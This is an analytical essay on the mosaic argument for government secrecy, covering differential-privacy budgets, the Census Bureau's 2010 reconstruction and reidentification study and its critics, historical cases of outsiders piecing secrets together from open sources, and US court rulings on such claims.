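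If one release can change the odds by a factor of at most e^ε, two can change them by at most e^ε × e^ε, or e^2ε. So k releases with a privacy loss of ε each have a total privacy loss of at most kε. Fifty releases at 0.1 each have a total loss of at most 5, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 148 and raises the limit on the attacker's confidence about Ann from 52.5 to 99.3 per cent. This is a worst case, and the real loss may be much smaller. But an agency could approve 50 cautious releases one by one and then be able to guarantee little protection.

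This rule holds only if each release stays within its limit given everything released before it. The two cards, each of which appears to reveal nothing alone but which together reveal everything, don't meet that condition. Card B stays within its limit only while card A is secret. Once the number 7 is public, card B gives the sailing time exactly, so its privacy loss has no limit. An agency that uses differential privacy avoids this by drawing fresh random noise for every release.

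### What the 2010 census tables revealed

The US Census Bureau tested reconstruction on its own publications. It had released more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many for single census blocks, which can have only one resident. Before making the tables, it had swapped some households' records between locations to protect privacy. It treated the swapped file of individual records as confidential but assumed that tables made from it were safe to publish.

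In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tried to rebuild the census's individual records from 34 of its 180 published sets of tables. Their simplest example is a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with one resident. One table shows that the resident is white, another that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and another that he is not Hispanic. For larger blocks, the researchers turned every published total into an equation and used a computer to find a set of records that satisfied all the equations.

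They also calculated how much any two solutions could differ. In 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one solution was possible. An attacker could therefore know, without seeing any confidential data, that the reconstructed records for these blocks exactly matched the swapped file when ages were put into 38 groups. Nationally, 91.9 per cent of the reconstructed records matched people's actual census answers on age group, sex, race, ethnicity and block. With exact ages, 46.6 per cent matched.

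An earlier version of the experiment used 32 sets of tables. With two more sets, which gave more detail on race for everybody and for adults, the records of 14.3 million more people could be reconstructed with certainty. That is a large marginal contribution from tables that contain only counts of people by race. As with the warship, the figure depends on the other tables already being public.

Reconstructed records have no names, so the researchers matched them by block, sex and age to lists of named people, then checked whether the race and ethnicity they had inferred were correct. With commercial lists from around 2010, they attempted 166.1 million matches and got 68.5 million right, or 41.2 per cent. To imitate an attacker with excellent information, they also used the names, addresses, sexes and ages from the census itself, and got 208.5 million of 267.8 million matches right, or 77.9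 per cent.

Critics of those totals asked how many records an attacker would get right by guessing. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) examined early results in which 46.48 per cent of reconstructed records matched someone on the same block. They simulated 10,000 blocks and found that a random combination of age and sex matched some resident 52.6 per cent of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would be correct in 77.8 per cent of cases. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9 per cent, not far below the bureau's figure.

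In blocks with fewer than ten people, however, the bureau matched just over 20 per cent, while random guesses matched 2.6 per cent even on age and sex alone. Ruggles and Van Riper suggested that the published tables give ages in five-year groups, so an attacker would guess the exact year correctly about one time in five. But they thereby conceded that the tables reveal the age group, and they also wrote that anyone could rearrange the main table into individual records with near-perfect accuracy. Their better objections are to premises 2 and 3 rather than premise 1. They argue that no attacker would go to so much trouble and that census answers are not very sensitive.

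In *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, Francis (2022) used 2010 data that the Census Bureau had protected with its new noise-based method, and guessed that each person had the most common race and ethnicity on their block. His guesses were right 75 per cent of the time for 98 per cent of people, and he needed only their addresses. The bureau's own re-identification attack had the same accuracy for 85 per cent of people and also needed their age and sex. Francis did not think his guesses violated anyone's privacy, because a census is meant to let people learn about neighbourhoods. He concluded that the bureau had measured the wrong thing.

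Abowd and colleagues accept that distinction. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7 per cent of residents identified as white in 2020. Anyone can guess that a particular resident is white, and the guess would be just as good if she had never filled in the census form. The relevant measure is how much more an attacker learns because her answers are in the tables. Both sides therefore agree on measuring a marginal contribution, with the chance of guessing correctly without the fact as the baseline.

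The researchers therefore looked at people for whom guessing works badly. Each lived on a block with only one possible reconstruction, was the only person of their sex and age group on that block, and was not of its most common race and ethnicity. The table shows the percentage of attempted matches that were correct, both for this group and for the whole population.

| People and attacker's information | Reconstruction | Guessing the block's commonest group | Guessing in proportion to the block's groups |
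|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, commercial lists | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone, accurate lists | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Exposed minority, accurate lists | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

The critics are right about the population as a whole, and with commercial lists the simple guess does slightly better than the attack. The bureau's best evidence is the results for the exposed minority of 3.4 million people. The attack attempted about 2.4 million matches in this group, and 95 per cent of them were correct. An attacker could therefore learn the answers of about 2.3 million people, or about two thirds of the group, because they had taken part in the census.

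Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions would fit the tables. The calculation of how far reconstructions can differ largely answers this objection. Only one reconstruction is possible for the 97 million people, and nationwide any two can disagree about at most 20.1 per cent of records.

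For the 2020 census, the bureau adopted a method that uses differential privacy. When Abowd and colleagues applied it to the 2010 data, accuracy for the exposed minority fell from 95.2 to 21.8 per cent, about the same as proportional guessing. Swapping half of all households only reduced accuracy to 77.9 per cent. A version of the 1980 rules for withholding small numbers would have suppressed up to 87.7 per cent of the block-level tables used to draw voting districts.

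The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June, bans adding noise to any new Census Bureau statistics. The bureau must prefer coarser figures, such as wider age ranges, and may withhold data only as a last resort. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says that the ban also covers swapping, and that noise had raised concerns that the statistics were less accurate and trustworthy. The bureau admits that the permitted methods can mean less detail about small places and groups. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that many data experts think the order makes it harder, if not impossible, to publish useful local data while keeping people's answers confidential.

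### Why other agencies lack a disclosure budget

A reviewer who judges each release separately can correctly find no harm in any of 50 releases that together reveal the secret. With a cumulative budget, the answer to the fiftieth request depends on the first 49. The agency can also reserve the budget for the releases most useful to the public, instead of approving requests in the order they arrive until the budget runs out. A requester or a judge could ask how much of the budget the agency has already used and why the next item would use too much.

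The Census Bureau was unusually well placed to keep such a budget. It held all the records and controlled every table made from them, and differential privacy gave it an exact definition of the harm it was trying to limit. A navy doesn't control the tug company's bookings or what sailors' families post online. It also can't protect a leave calendar by adding random errors if the crew has to use it.

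The larger difficulty is the lack of an agreed unit for security harms. Nobody can say how many times worse it is to reveal a sailing date than an informer's name, or how much of either harm a budget should allow. Differential privacy has a clear unit, but mathematics still does not determine how large the total should be. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance* treats acceptable risk as a policy choice that evidence about the methods should inform. An agency that disliked publicity could set its budget close to zero, withhold nearly everything, and use the number to present its refusals as scientific.

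An agency can still use the subtraction without a common unit. It can keep a list of what it has released on a subject, decide what an adversary would be trying to do, and estimate the adversary's chance of success with and without the next fact. The estimate will often be a wide range. For the leave calendar, suppose an official knows that the tug booking and the tide table are public but is unsure about the food order. The official would put the calendar's contribution at 1/4 or 1/2, and would have to revise it to zero after finding the leave dates online.

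## Have outsiders assembled secrets from open facts?

Any estimate of what the leave calendar adds assumes that somebody will collect the other papers and see how they fit together. This assumption is premise 2 of the mosaic argument. In a few well-known cases that bear on it, outsiders worked out something sensitive, mostly from public material. Popular accounts of these cases tend to leave out the skill involved, the help from insiders, and the mistakes.

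### Berthold Jacob and the German army

Berthold Jacob was a German journalist and pacifist. As the story usually goes, he published the German army's order of battle (its units and their commanders) in the 1930s. The Gestapo kidnapped him to find out who had leaked it, and he told them he had taken all of it from newspapers.

Berthold Jacob was certainly kidnapped. According to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *Berthold Jacob*, he had exposed the army's secret rearmament. For this he faced several treason cases and spent nine months imprisoned in a fortress. He left Germany in 1932 and ran a press service in Strasbourg. In March 1935 the Gestapo used an informer to lure him to Basel, seized him there and took him to Germany.

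Jacob's *Das neue deutsche Heer und seine Führer* ("The New German Army and Its Leaders", 1936) is the book that best fits the story. But it lists officers as of mid-August 1936, so it can't have provoked a kidnapping seventeen months earlier. Jacob may have published an earlier list, in which case the story combines two publications.

He also probably had sources other than newspapers. After the kidnapping, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Believe Nazis Shot Jewish Writer* reported that German emigrants in Paris feared the Nazis had questioned him about his contacts and taken his correspondents' names from his notebook. If he had informants, he had a strong reason to protect them by telling the Gestapo that he read everything in the papers. Without knowing which entries came from print, one can't use the book to measure how much someone could learn from newspapers alone.

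The American Civil War provides better evidence for the method. *The long history of OSINT* (Block, 2023) quotes the memoirs of General Alexander, a Confederate officer, who wrote that his side's agents were mainly useful for supplying Northern newspapers. For a time the agents also counted the troops arriving in Washington, but the newspapers were more reliable. Alexander wrote that by tabulating the arrivals and the brigades they joined, the Confederates always knew the enemy's strength "quite accurately". He was judging his own side's work, but his claim is plausible. Block also cites a sample of 18 newspapers from the second half of December 1860, in which 1,423 of 3,079 items about secession contained information that an intelligence service might have used.

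This kind of tabulation requires patience and a steady supply of newspapers, but not much insight. If a censor had removed one report of an arriving regiment, Alexander's total would have been off by one regiment.

### The Yale report

In 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates wanted to know what Soviet leaders could learn about American forces with very little spying. Its director, William Langer, arranged for scholars at Yale to find out from unclassified printed material. Kent's *The Yale Report*, an insider's account written some twenty years later, says that the historian William Dunham recruited 15 people from seven departments, including classics and English. All were trained researchers, and a few had worked in naval intelligence during the war. They spent 99 person-weeks over one summer and produced 627 pages.

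The report gave the locations of 251 army units and described the navy's ships and the air force's aircraft. It also correctly identified the navy's first unit able to deliver an atomic weapon. The navy had classified that fact as secret, and Kent thought it was right to do so.

President Truman made the report famous at a press conference on 4 October 1951. Defending a new executive order on secrecy, he said that newspapers and "slick magazines" had revealed 95 per cent of the country's secret information. The figure probably grew out of a remark by Kent, who had told the CIA's director at a social gathering that the report was "probably about 90 percent correct". Kent called this a guess, and he had only skimmed the conclusions. He was also estimating the report's accuracy, and a report can be 90 per cent correct while containing only a small share of a country's secrets. Most of the material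 came from official and semi-official releases, so the press was not mainly responsible for revealing it.

One part of the report eventually got a proper check. A physicist on the team had estimated that the United States had between 600 and 2,400 atomic bombs, most likely about 1,500. Two decades later, an official who knew the true number told Kent that the estimate was too high and that the error was avoidable. The physicist had missed two pieces of public information, one in a Canadian report on a Soviet spy ring and the other in the Atomic Energy Commission's reports to Congress. With those and more expertise, he could have come very close.

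Whether withholding one item would have stopped the Yale team depends on the chapter. Hiding one army unit would have removed one entry out of 251. The bomb estimate depended on a handful of numbers, and missing two of them was enough to spoil it. Withholding the critical number in the Canadian report would have hindered the Yale team but not the Soviet Union, whose agent had stolen it before the Canadians published it.

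The CIA also commissioned a companion study in which other scholars were to act as Soviet analysts and estimate what the United States was likely to do. The result was so disappointing that the office filed it without circulating it. Public documents were a good guide to the country's forces but a poor guide to its intentions.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment to test whether a few capable physicists could produce a credible weapon design from unclassified literature. "Nth country" then meant whichever country might get the bomb next.

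Frank's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967), the laboratory's own account, records three participants, all of whom had finished doctorates in experimental physics in 1964. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began work half-time in May 1964, and Robert Selden joined them full-time in March 1965. According to a 2003 *Guardian* headline, two students had built an atom bomb. The summary of Stober's *No Experience Necessary* (2003) mentions "three post-docs with no nuclear knowledge", which is an exaggeration. They knew very little about weapons, but Dobson had taught himself some nuclear physics for his thesis, and Selden had taken a one-semester course from a veteran of Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory.

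They were also unusually able. The National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, reports that James Frank, who edited the summary report, put all three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Asked whether just any three physicists could have succeeded, he suggested that they could not.

Wellerstein's *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012) points out that the physicists didn't build anything. The rules required them to assume that any material could be made into any shape, which removed manufacturing from the problem. They could also propose experiments, and senior laboratory staff wrote back with what the results would have been. A real country could not have found those answers in a library and would have needed to do the experiments itself.

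The work took three person-years over two and a half years, instead of the single year the laboratory had planned. Dobson later recalled Frank saying that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design for the 1967 report thought that confidence in its predicted yield was unwarranted. The result is remarkable even on their cautious reading, but it came more from expertise than from collecting open facts. The designers wrote that a public study of 1960 had already reached the first of their three levels of understanding. They reached the other two through their own calculations.

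No single publication seems to have been essential, so withholding one article would probably not have stopped the designers. They named two advantages over the scientists at wartime Los Alamos. They knew that a bomb was possible, as everyone had since Hiroshima, and they had a large literature from several fields published since 1945.

The Department of Energy withholds their entire bibliography, although every item in it was unclassified. By Quist's rule, a bare compilation of public items should be public too, but this list also contains the judgment of three talented physicists who spent years learning which publications were worth reading. Releasing it would give that judgment to anybody. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, found it hard to fault the department's caution, even though he was writing for an organisation that exists to get records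 released. This is probably the best example in the four cases of a harmless-looking document that deserved protection.

### Howard Morland and the hydrogen bomb

Howard Morland was a journalist and anti-nuclear campaigner who wanted to show that outsiders could work out how a hydrogen bomb operates. By his account (Morland 2005), he began asking questions in January 1978 and had a drawing ready to publish by December. Wellerstein (2008) writes in *From classified to commonplace* that the work took two years, but Morland's dates fit a single year better. Morland read encyclopedias, took the unclassified tours of six weapons factories on a travel allowance of $500, and interviewed physicists. Wellerstein says he had no extensive scientific background.

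Morland's sources were not entirely open. He took the last step in November 1978, when he showed an encyclopedia drawing to a Manhattan Project veteran at Los Alamos, who remarked that something was missing from it. Morland says that everything then came to him "in a flash". The remark helped him more than another factory tour would have, because it came from someone who had worked on bombs and he could use it to decide which of his ideas to keep.

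The government sued when *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine, prepared to publish his article. It argued that it could censor even information from public sources if that information, once "drawn together, synthesized and collated", threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. This is the boldest form of the mosaic argument, because the government was trying to silence a private citizen who had assembled the information himself.

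In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the trial judge, Warren, granted a preliminary injunction against publishing the disputed technical passages of Morland's article. He found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public, so his decision did not rest on compilation alone. But he added that, even where the facts were public, the court had to recognise the skill Morland had needed to pick out the relevant information and make the right guesses.

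Warren then asked, in effect, how much difference the article would make. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and a team of able scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that fail and get the bomb sooner. Only five countries had the bomb 26 years after the first American test, which he took as a sign that it was difficult to build. That is weak evidence that lack of information was the obstacle, because the industrial requirements he described could explain the small number equally well.

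The deciding factor for the judge was a "disparity of risk". Wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe freedom of the press, while wrongly ruling against the government could contribute to nuclear annihilation. But this reasoning would justify withholding anything said to risk a terrible enough outcome, however unlikely, unless the judge also estimates how much publication changes the odds.

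The injunction lasted less than six months. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a weapons report on an open shelf in the library at Los Alamos. The government replied that readers would need Morland's article to understand the report, which was another mosaic claim, and the injunction stayed in place. Then Chuck Hansen, who was not involved in the lawsuit, circulated his own account of the secret in an open letter to a senator. A newspaper published the letter, and the government dropped the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, 1979), and Morland's article appeared in the November issue.

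A month later the magazine printed a full page of his corrections. Morland has since written that the ideas the government tried to suppress were wrong. He found some of his errors through the lawsuit, because he could see from the redacted court papers which points the experts had argued about. This supports the worry that an official who explains why a fact matters may give something away, though in this case the clues came from a court fight over secrecy.

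Silencing the veteran might have stopped Morland that autumn, but it would not have stopped Hansen. Hansen's version had many mistakes, yet it was close enough for the government to give up. According to Wellerstein, no country that lacked hydrogen bombs before the article developed them during the rest of the Cold War, with the possible exception of Israel. This suggests that lack of information was not the main obstacle to building them, though it doesn't prove that publication was harmless.

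### Collectors, experts and unrecorded failures

Alexander's tables and most of the Yale report came from patiently collecting many small facts, each of which added about as much as the next. Outsiders can clearly do this, and removing one fact makes little difference to the result. Sean Gorman did the same kind of work when he mapped America's fibre-optic network as a graduate student.

The bomb designs depended on insight. Warren gave the example of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Taylor hardly needed to combine sources, since he could see in one published picture what other readers could not. Keeping such a picture secret would protect real information. Quist's advice to assume a highly qualified reader makes most sense here, but it is hard to follow, because an official would have to know as much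 physics as Taylor to realise what the picture revealed.

This evidence does not show how likely an adversary is to succeed, because successes become famous and failures usually leave no trace. A few failures are known from the Morland case. George Rathjens, a professor at MIT, had for years challenged his political science graduate students to work out the hydrogen bomb secret, and none of them managed it. Ralph Lapp, a Manhattan Project veteran who had published more about the hydrogen bomb than anybody else, did not know it either. Counting only Morland and Hansen would make the puzzle seem much easier than it was.

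The record also leaves out successes, because an intelligence service that assembles a secret has every reason to keep quiet. Kent thought the Soviets had very probably worked out the size of the American bomb stockpile, but he had no Soviet document to confirm it. The commissioned exercises are better evidence than the famous exploits, since somebody decided to run them before knowing the results. But Livermore and Yale picked capable people, so the results show more about what a competent state could do than about what an average troublemaker could.

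### How AI changes the cost of assembly

Most of Yale's 99 person-weeks went on finding documents, reading them and copying facts into lists. Language models do this sort of work quickly and cheaply, so the labor required no longer limits it to governments and universities. It is less certain that they would save effort on work like Morland's. He learned a good deal from factory visits and a face-to-face conversation, and one of his encyclopedia drawings accompanied an article by Lapp, who did not know the secret. A model that had read the same encyclopedias would still have needed a way to tell which drawing to trust. The Livermore physicists needed experimental results, and getting those still means paying for the experiments.

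Releasing a single fact can become more dangerous when facts are easier to combine. In the salary example, two lists reveal a named person's pay only when put together. Suppose one list is already public and there is no other way to learn anyone's pay. If there is a 5 per cent chance that someone would match the lists by hand, releasing the second adds 5 percentage points to the risk of disclosure. If software raises that chance to 90 per cent, releasing the same list adds 90 points. An official who had released such lists safely for years would then have good reason to stop.

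The same software can make withholding pointless when there are several ways to reach the secret. Suppose public papers offer ten independent ways to work out a warship's sailing date, each of which succeeds 30 per cent of the time. A spy with time to try only one has a 30 per cent chance, which the navy can reduce to zero by withholding a paper that method depends on. A spy whose software tries all ten has a chance of about 97 per cent, and withholding the same paper reduces it only to 96 per cent. To reduce it to 30 per cent, the navy would have to block nine of the ten.

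Software makes the spy far more dangerous, but it also cuts the paper's marginal contribution from 30 points to about one. Defenders of secrecy can fairly cite the greater danger, and critics can fairly cite the paper's smaller contribution. Which side is right about a particular record depends on whether the adversary can reach the same answer without it. Jacob's readers and the Yale team had many other ways to their answers, but the Yale physicist overlooked two numbers and found no other way to his.

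## How American courts judge the claim in national-security cases

American courts seldom ask whether an adversary could reach the same conclusion without the disputed record. Suppose a newspaper sues under FOIA for a navy leave calendar. The outcome would depend on a naval officer's declaration that the calendar is dangerous to release when combined with other facts. Since the late 1970s, judges have usually accepted such declarations in national-security cases.

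The exemption determines what the officer has to prove. Under Exemption 1, the agency must be able to describe the damage from disclosure, while under Exemption 3 it has to show only that the record falls within a secrecy statute. Congress has already decided that such information deserves protection, so the agency need not show that releasing a particular record would cause harm. A mosaic claim is therefore easier to make under Exemption 3, where the CIA has to argue only that a fact could help someone identify an intelligence source or method.

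An agency that makes a mosaic claim still bears the burden of proof. Its declaration should also describe the other facts and explain how someone would combine them with the withheld record. Judges have differed widely over how much of this detail to require.

### Lists of unclassified titles

Two trial judges in Washington gave opposite answers to almost the same question within two years. The earlier case concerned the *Technical Abstract Bulletin*, an index of technical reports prepared for the Defense Department. The department classified the index as Confidential, although most of the reports were unclassified and its staff had rewritten the titles of the classified ones so that every title was unclassified. According to Quist, the department had issued the index openly for several years before deciding that it revealed the direction of military research.

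In *Florence v. United States Department of Defense* (1976), Judge Green held that the duty to segregate records required the department to release every unclassified entry in the index, without deciding whether the index itself was properly classified. All the titles were unclassified, so the department released the whole index. If every judge reasoned this way, no agency could use section 1.7(e) to refuse a FOIA request, because a compilation under that section consists entirely of unclassified items.

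Morton Halperin, a former official of the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president on foreign policy and defence, brought the later case. He had helped set up the council's system of numbered memoranda, some of which ordered studies while others recorded the president's decisions. He asked for two lists, one for each kind of memorandum, giving every title since January 1969. No such lists existed, so the council's staff compiled them and then classified both as Secret.

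In *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978), Judge Oberdorfer allowed the council to withhold its lists of document titles in full because of the "total effect" of the unclassified titles. Officials feared that a foreign analyst with the full lists could see which problems worried the president and when, and which documents were most worth stealing. They conceded that releasing a small number of the unclassified titles would do no damage. Oberdorfer, who did not read the lists, saw no way to "slice the list thin enough" to remove the danger and still have a list.

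In a footnote, however, Oberdorfer left Halperin free to request an edited list of the unclassified titles in "scrambled" order, if such a list ever existed. This suggests that much of the secret lay in the sequence, which linked each subject to a time. Quist thought so too, and treated the dates as information that the compilers had added. If the sequence was the problem, a clerk could have shuffled the titles in an afternoon, but Oberdorfer thought that FOIA did not let a court require this.

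Halperin also argued that the lists would mislead a foreign analyst, because the president made many important decisions outside the memorandum system. Halperin knew that system from the inside, and his argument challenged premise 1. Oberdorfer treated it as a difference of opinion between Halperin and the officials then in charge, and he sided with the officials.

*American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987) was another case about the *Technical Abstract Bulletin*, which a Quaker organisation had requested. The trial judge ruled for the department. The Third Circuit appeals court accepted that a compilation could be classified but wanted more facts, including whether a significant number of the entries also appeared in the National Technical Information Service's catalogue, which anyone could read in a public library.

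This comes closer to measuring a marginal contribution than anything in the other title cases. If the library catalogue had contained nine tenths of the entries, an adversary could already have seen most of the trends, and the department would have had to explain what the remaining tenth revealed. The question seems to have gone unanswered. Quist reports that by the time the trial judge took up the case again, the department had replaced the bulletin with a version that left some information out. The Quakers argued that the department could therefore have separated the sensitive parts of the old bulletins too. The judge refused to order the release of the old bulletins and, as of 1991, had filed no written opinion.

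### Legal bills and research institutions

Halperin went to court again to find out what the CIA paid private lawyers. The agency gave him documents with the lawyers' names and fees removed. In *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), the D.C. Circuit accepted the agency's explanation that a trained analyst might infer a large covert operation from a large legal bill, and that a hostile intelligence service could watch a lawyer whose name it knew. The court compared each item of intelligence to a piece of a jigsaw puzzle, which may help someone place other pieces even if it is unimportant by itself.

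The argument that a lawyer's bill could reveal an operation is at least specific. It is strongest for a single dated bill and very weak for a yearly total covering many lawyers. But the court did not think it should question the agency on such points. In a passage that Perlin quotes in *Defense and Deference* (2020), it said that once the agency's reasons are plausible, a judge "is not to conduct a detailed inquiry" into whether they are right.

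The Supreme Court endorsed mosaic reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). From 1953 to 1966 the CIA funded research on controlling human behaviour under a programme called MKULTRA. Two requesters sought the names of the researchers and their institutions. The CIA named the institutions that consented and relied on Exemption 3 to withhold the rest. The court held that anyone who supplies information the agency needs for its intelligence work is an intelligence source, even without a promise of secrecy. It also allowed the agency to withhold institutions' names, because an observer might use them to work out who the researchers were.

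This second step is a fairly good mosaic argument. Someone who knows the university, the subject and the year can search the university's publications for likely names. The argument's weakness is that nobody had to show what damage would follow from naming a scientist two or three decades later. Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, agreed with the result but thought the definition of a source too broad. He objected that it let the agency avoid Exemption 1, which would have required the agency to meet the standards for classification.

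A later case illustrates his concern. In *Fitzgibbon v. CIA*, a trial judge read the agency's secret affidavits and ordered it to release some classified information. The appeals court told him to reconsider in light of *Sims*, and he then found that most of the material was protected. According to the Justice Department's *History of Exemption 1 Disclosure Orders* (1995), the appeals court reversed the rest of his order in 1990, relying only on Exemption 3.

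The jigsaw comparison was less successful outside intelligence work. In *Arieff v. Department of the Navy*, a reporter asked for the quantities of prescription drugs the Navy supplied to the doctor's office that serves Congress, without patients' names. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1982) reports that the trial judge cited *Halperin v. CIA* and refused to order disclosure. He thought that knowing a certain drug had been prescribed could be the "missing link" for someone who already knew a little about a member's health. The D.C. Circuit reversed him in 1983, holding that FOIA's privacy exemption requires more than a mere possibility of exposing someone. The trial judge's reasoning was at least as specific as the CIA's had been, but the Navy could not ask for the same deference about prescriptions.

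### One rating at a time

Jack Taylor, a reporter for *The Daily Oklahoman*, asked the Army for its readiness ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. Each unit had ratings in four resource areas. An Army regulation stated that a single unit's ratings were unclassified, but the Army refused the request, arguing that all 168 sets together would reveal its overall military capability. It also said that the regulation referred only to the raw data behind the ratings.

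The trial judge ordered the Army to release the ratings almost immediately. The judge pointed out that 168 people could each request one unit's ratings, which were unclassified under the Army's own rules, and together assemble the complete set. The Army replied in an affidavit that it would have noticed such an attempt "at a very early stage" and refused the requests.

The judge's point, like Quist's practical objection, is about premise 4. The Army's best answer would have been that refusing to hand over the full set causes a useful delay. If it answered one request a week, collecting 168 sets of ratings would take more than three years, and the first ones would be badly out of date by the end.

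But requesters could all write on the same day, and the Army could then prevent the compilation only by refusing some of them. Suppose it has released the ratings of 39 units and a fortieth person asks for another. A refusal could make sense, because the fortieth set adds to what the other 39 reveal. The Army would in effect be limiting how many units' ratings it releases in total. It could not do that while its regulation said that any single unit's ratings were unclassified, and it would also have to explain why the fortieth requester has less right to the information than the first.

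The Army seems to have recognised the problem. Immediately after first refusing Taylor, it changed the regulation to make a single unit's ratings Confidential. This was the right step under the keystone principle. It also supports the trial judge's reasoning, since the Army could close the gap only by classifying the parts.

The D.C. Circuit reversed the order in *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), in an opinion by Senior Judge Cowen. The court relied on three generals who swore that the Army had always regarded the ratings as classified, even though the regulation had been in force for about 18 years. It said that an Army regulation could not override the president's executive order, and it rejected the argument about separate requests after citing the Army's assurance that it would have detected them. The court also said that affidavits about classification deserve "the utmost deference".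 In *Halkin* four years earlier, it had reserved that phrase for the state secrets privilege and given FOIA affidavits only "substantial weight".

Quist was not convinced by the generals' description of the Army's combat potential as the "added factor". He thought it was simply what a reader could deduce from the ratings.

### The detainees of 2001

While investigating the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government detained more than 700 people on immigration charges, and others on criminal charges or as witnesses. On 21 September the chief immigration judge ordered his colleagues to close every deportation hearing that the government designated "special interest". Journalists challenged the order in two courts, and the government defended it in both with sworn statements that terrorists could combine small details from many hearings to learn how much investigators knew.

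*Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft* (2002) concerned Rabih Haddad, who had helped found an Islamic charity and overstayed a tourist visa. The Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment gives the public a right to attend deportation hearings, so the government could close one only for a compelling reason and no more widely than necessary. The court accepted that protecting the investigation was a compelling reason and did not dispute that small details might help terrorists. But it objected that the order closed every hearing in the category without a judge considering whether each one would reveal something dangerous. It added that the government could use the mosaic argument to close any proceeding that touched on national security.

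Six weeks later, in *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft* (2002), the Third Circuit upheld the same order by two votes to one. The court acknowledged that the government's fears were somewhat speculative, but held that the public had no constitutional right to attend deportation hearings, partly because open hearings might endanger security. The government therefore never had to show that it was necessary to close all of them. The dissenting judge would have presumed the hearings open and let immigration judges close them case by case.

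The two courts used much the same evidence to answer different questions. The Sixth Circuit asked whether the danger justified an exception to a right, so it was natural to ask about individual hearings. The Third Circuit needed only a general account of the danger because it was deciding whether the right existed at all. The Supreme Court declined to hear the New Jersey case, leaving the disagreement unresolved.

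In *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003), civil liberties groups had used FOIA to request the names of the detainees and their lawyers, the dates and places of the arrests, and the reasons for them. The trial judge ordered the department to release the names. The D.C. Circuit reversed her by two votes to one and allowed the department to withhold everything. It decided the case under a law-enforcement exemption but gave the department the same deference it would receive in a case about classified records.

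The majority thought that a complete list would give terrorists a "composite picture" of the investigation, showing them which members the government had caught and which they could still use. This is a reasonable account of what completeness adds. A terrorist group could infer from a member's absence from a complete list that investigators probably had not found that person, whereas it learns of only one detention when a detainee telephones a newspaper. The majority relied on this difference when the groups seeking the list pointed out that detainees were already free to identify themselves.

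Judge Tatel, in dissent, accused the majority of having "converted deference into acquiescence". He objected that the department had treated all the detainees alike, even though it had found no link between many of them and terrorism. It had not explained how naming someone with no connection to the attacks would help the people who planned them. He also thought the majority had filled gaps in the department's case with its own assumptions, and that the public had a strong interest in knowing whether the government was holding people lawfully. Two weeks before the ruling, the Justice Department's inspector general had reported that some guards at a Brooklyn jail had abused detainees.

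Tatel's objection does not fully answer the point about completeness, because if the department removed the innocent names, readers would infer that the remaining people were under suspicion. The objection is stronger against the refusal to name any lawyers or release any dates. The majority did not require the department to consider each piece of information separately, so nobody had to work out whether a partial release was safe.

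The government lost *Gerstein v. Department of Justice* (2005), in which a reporter asked how often federal prosecutors used delayed-notice warrants, which let investigators search a place and tell the owner afterwards. The department resisted releasing a compilation showing each office's use of the warrants, but a federal judge in California rejected its mosaic argument. The argument was hard to sustain because Congress had written the technique into the Patriot Act, so a criminal who read the law already knew that a secret search was possible anywhere in the country.

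### Why judges defer

The U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* lists the reasons judges have given for deferring to officials. Judges think that a mistake could do serious harm, and that officials can see "the whole picture" while a judge sees one record. They also say the Constitution makes national security mainly the president's responsibility. One judge wrote after the 2001 attacks that the enemy had "capabilities beyond the capacity of the judiciary to explore". Some judges avoid reading many secret documents because every extra reader makes a leak more likely.

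Judges' lack of expertise would be a better reason for deferring to agencies if they listened more readily to other experts. The guide lists people whose opinions courts have set aside in these cases, including a former ambassador who had written some of the disputed records, a retired admiral and a retired CIA historian. One fair concern is that people who have left government may not know what adversaries have learned since, but the agency could put those facts in its declaration. That concern also does not justify ignoring a witness like Halperin, whose objection was about how the system worked.

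Judges also treat public information differently depending on who brings it up. When an agency makes a mosaic claim, anything an adversary might have read counts as a piece of the mosaic. One court deferred to the CIA's judgment that a budget figure, combined with what was already public, would reveal too much about trends in its spending. But when a requester argues that a record's contents are already public, the D.C. Circuit counts only official disclosures that match the withheld information and are at least as specific, so press reports and former officials' memoirs do not qualify. Another court allowed the CIA to withhold 180,000 pages about Guatemala even though much had been published about the agency's role in the 1954 coup.

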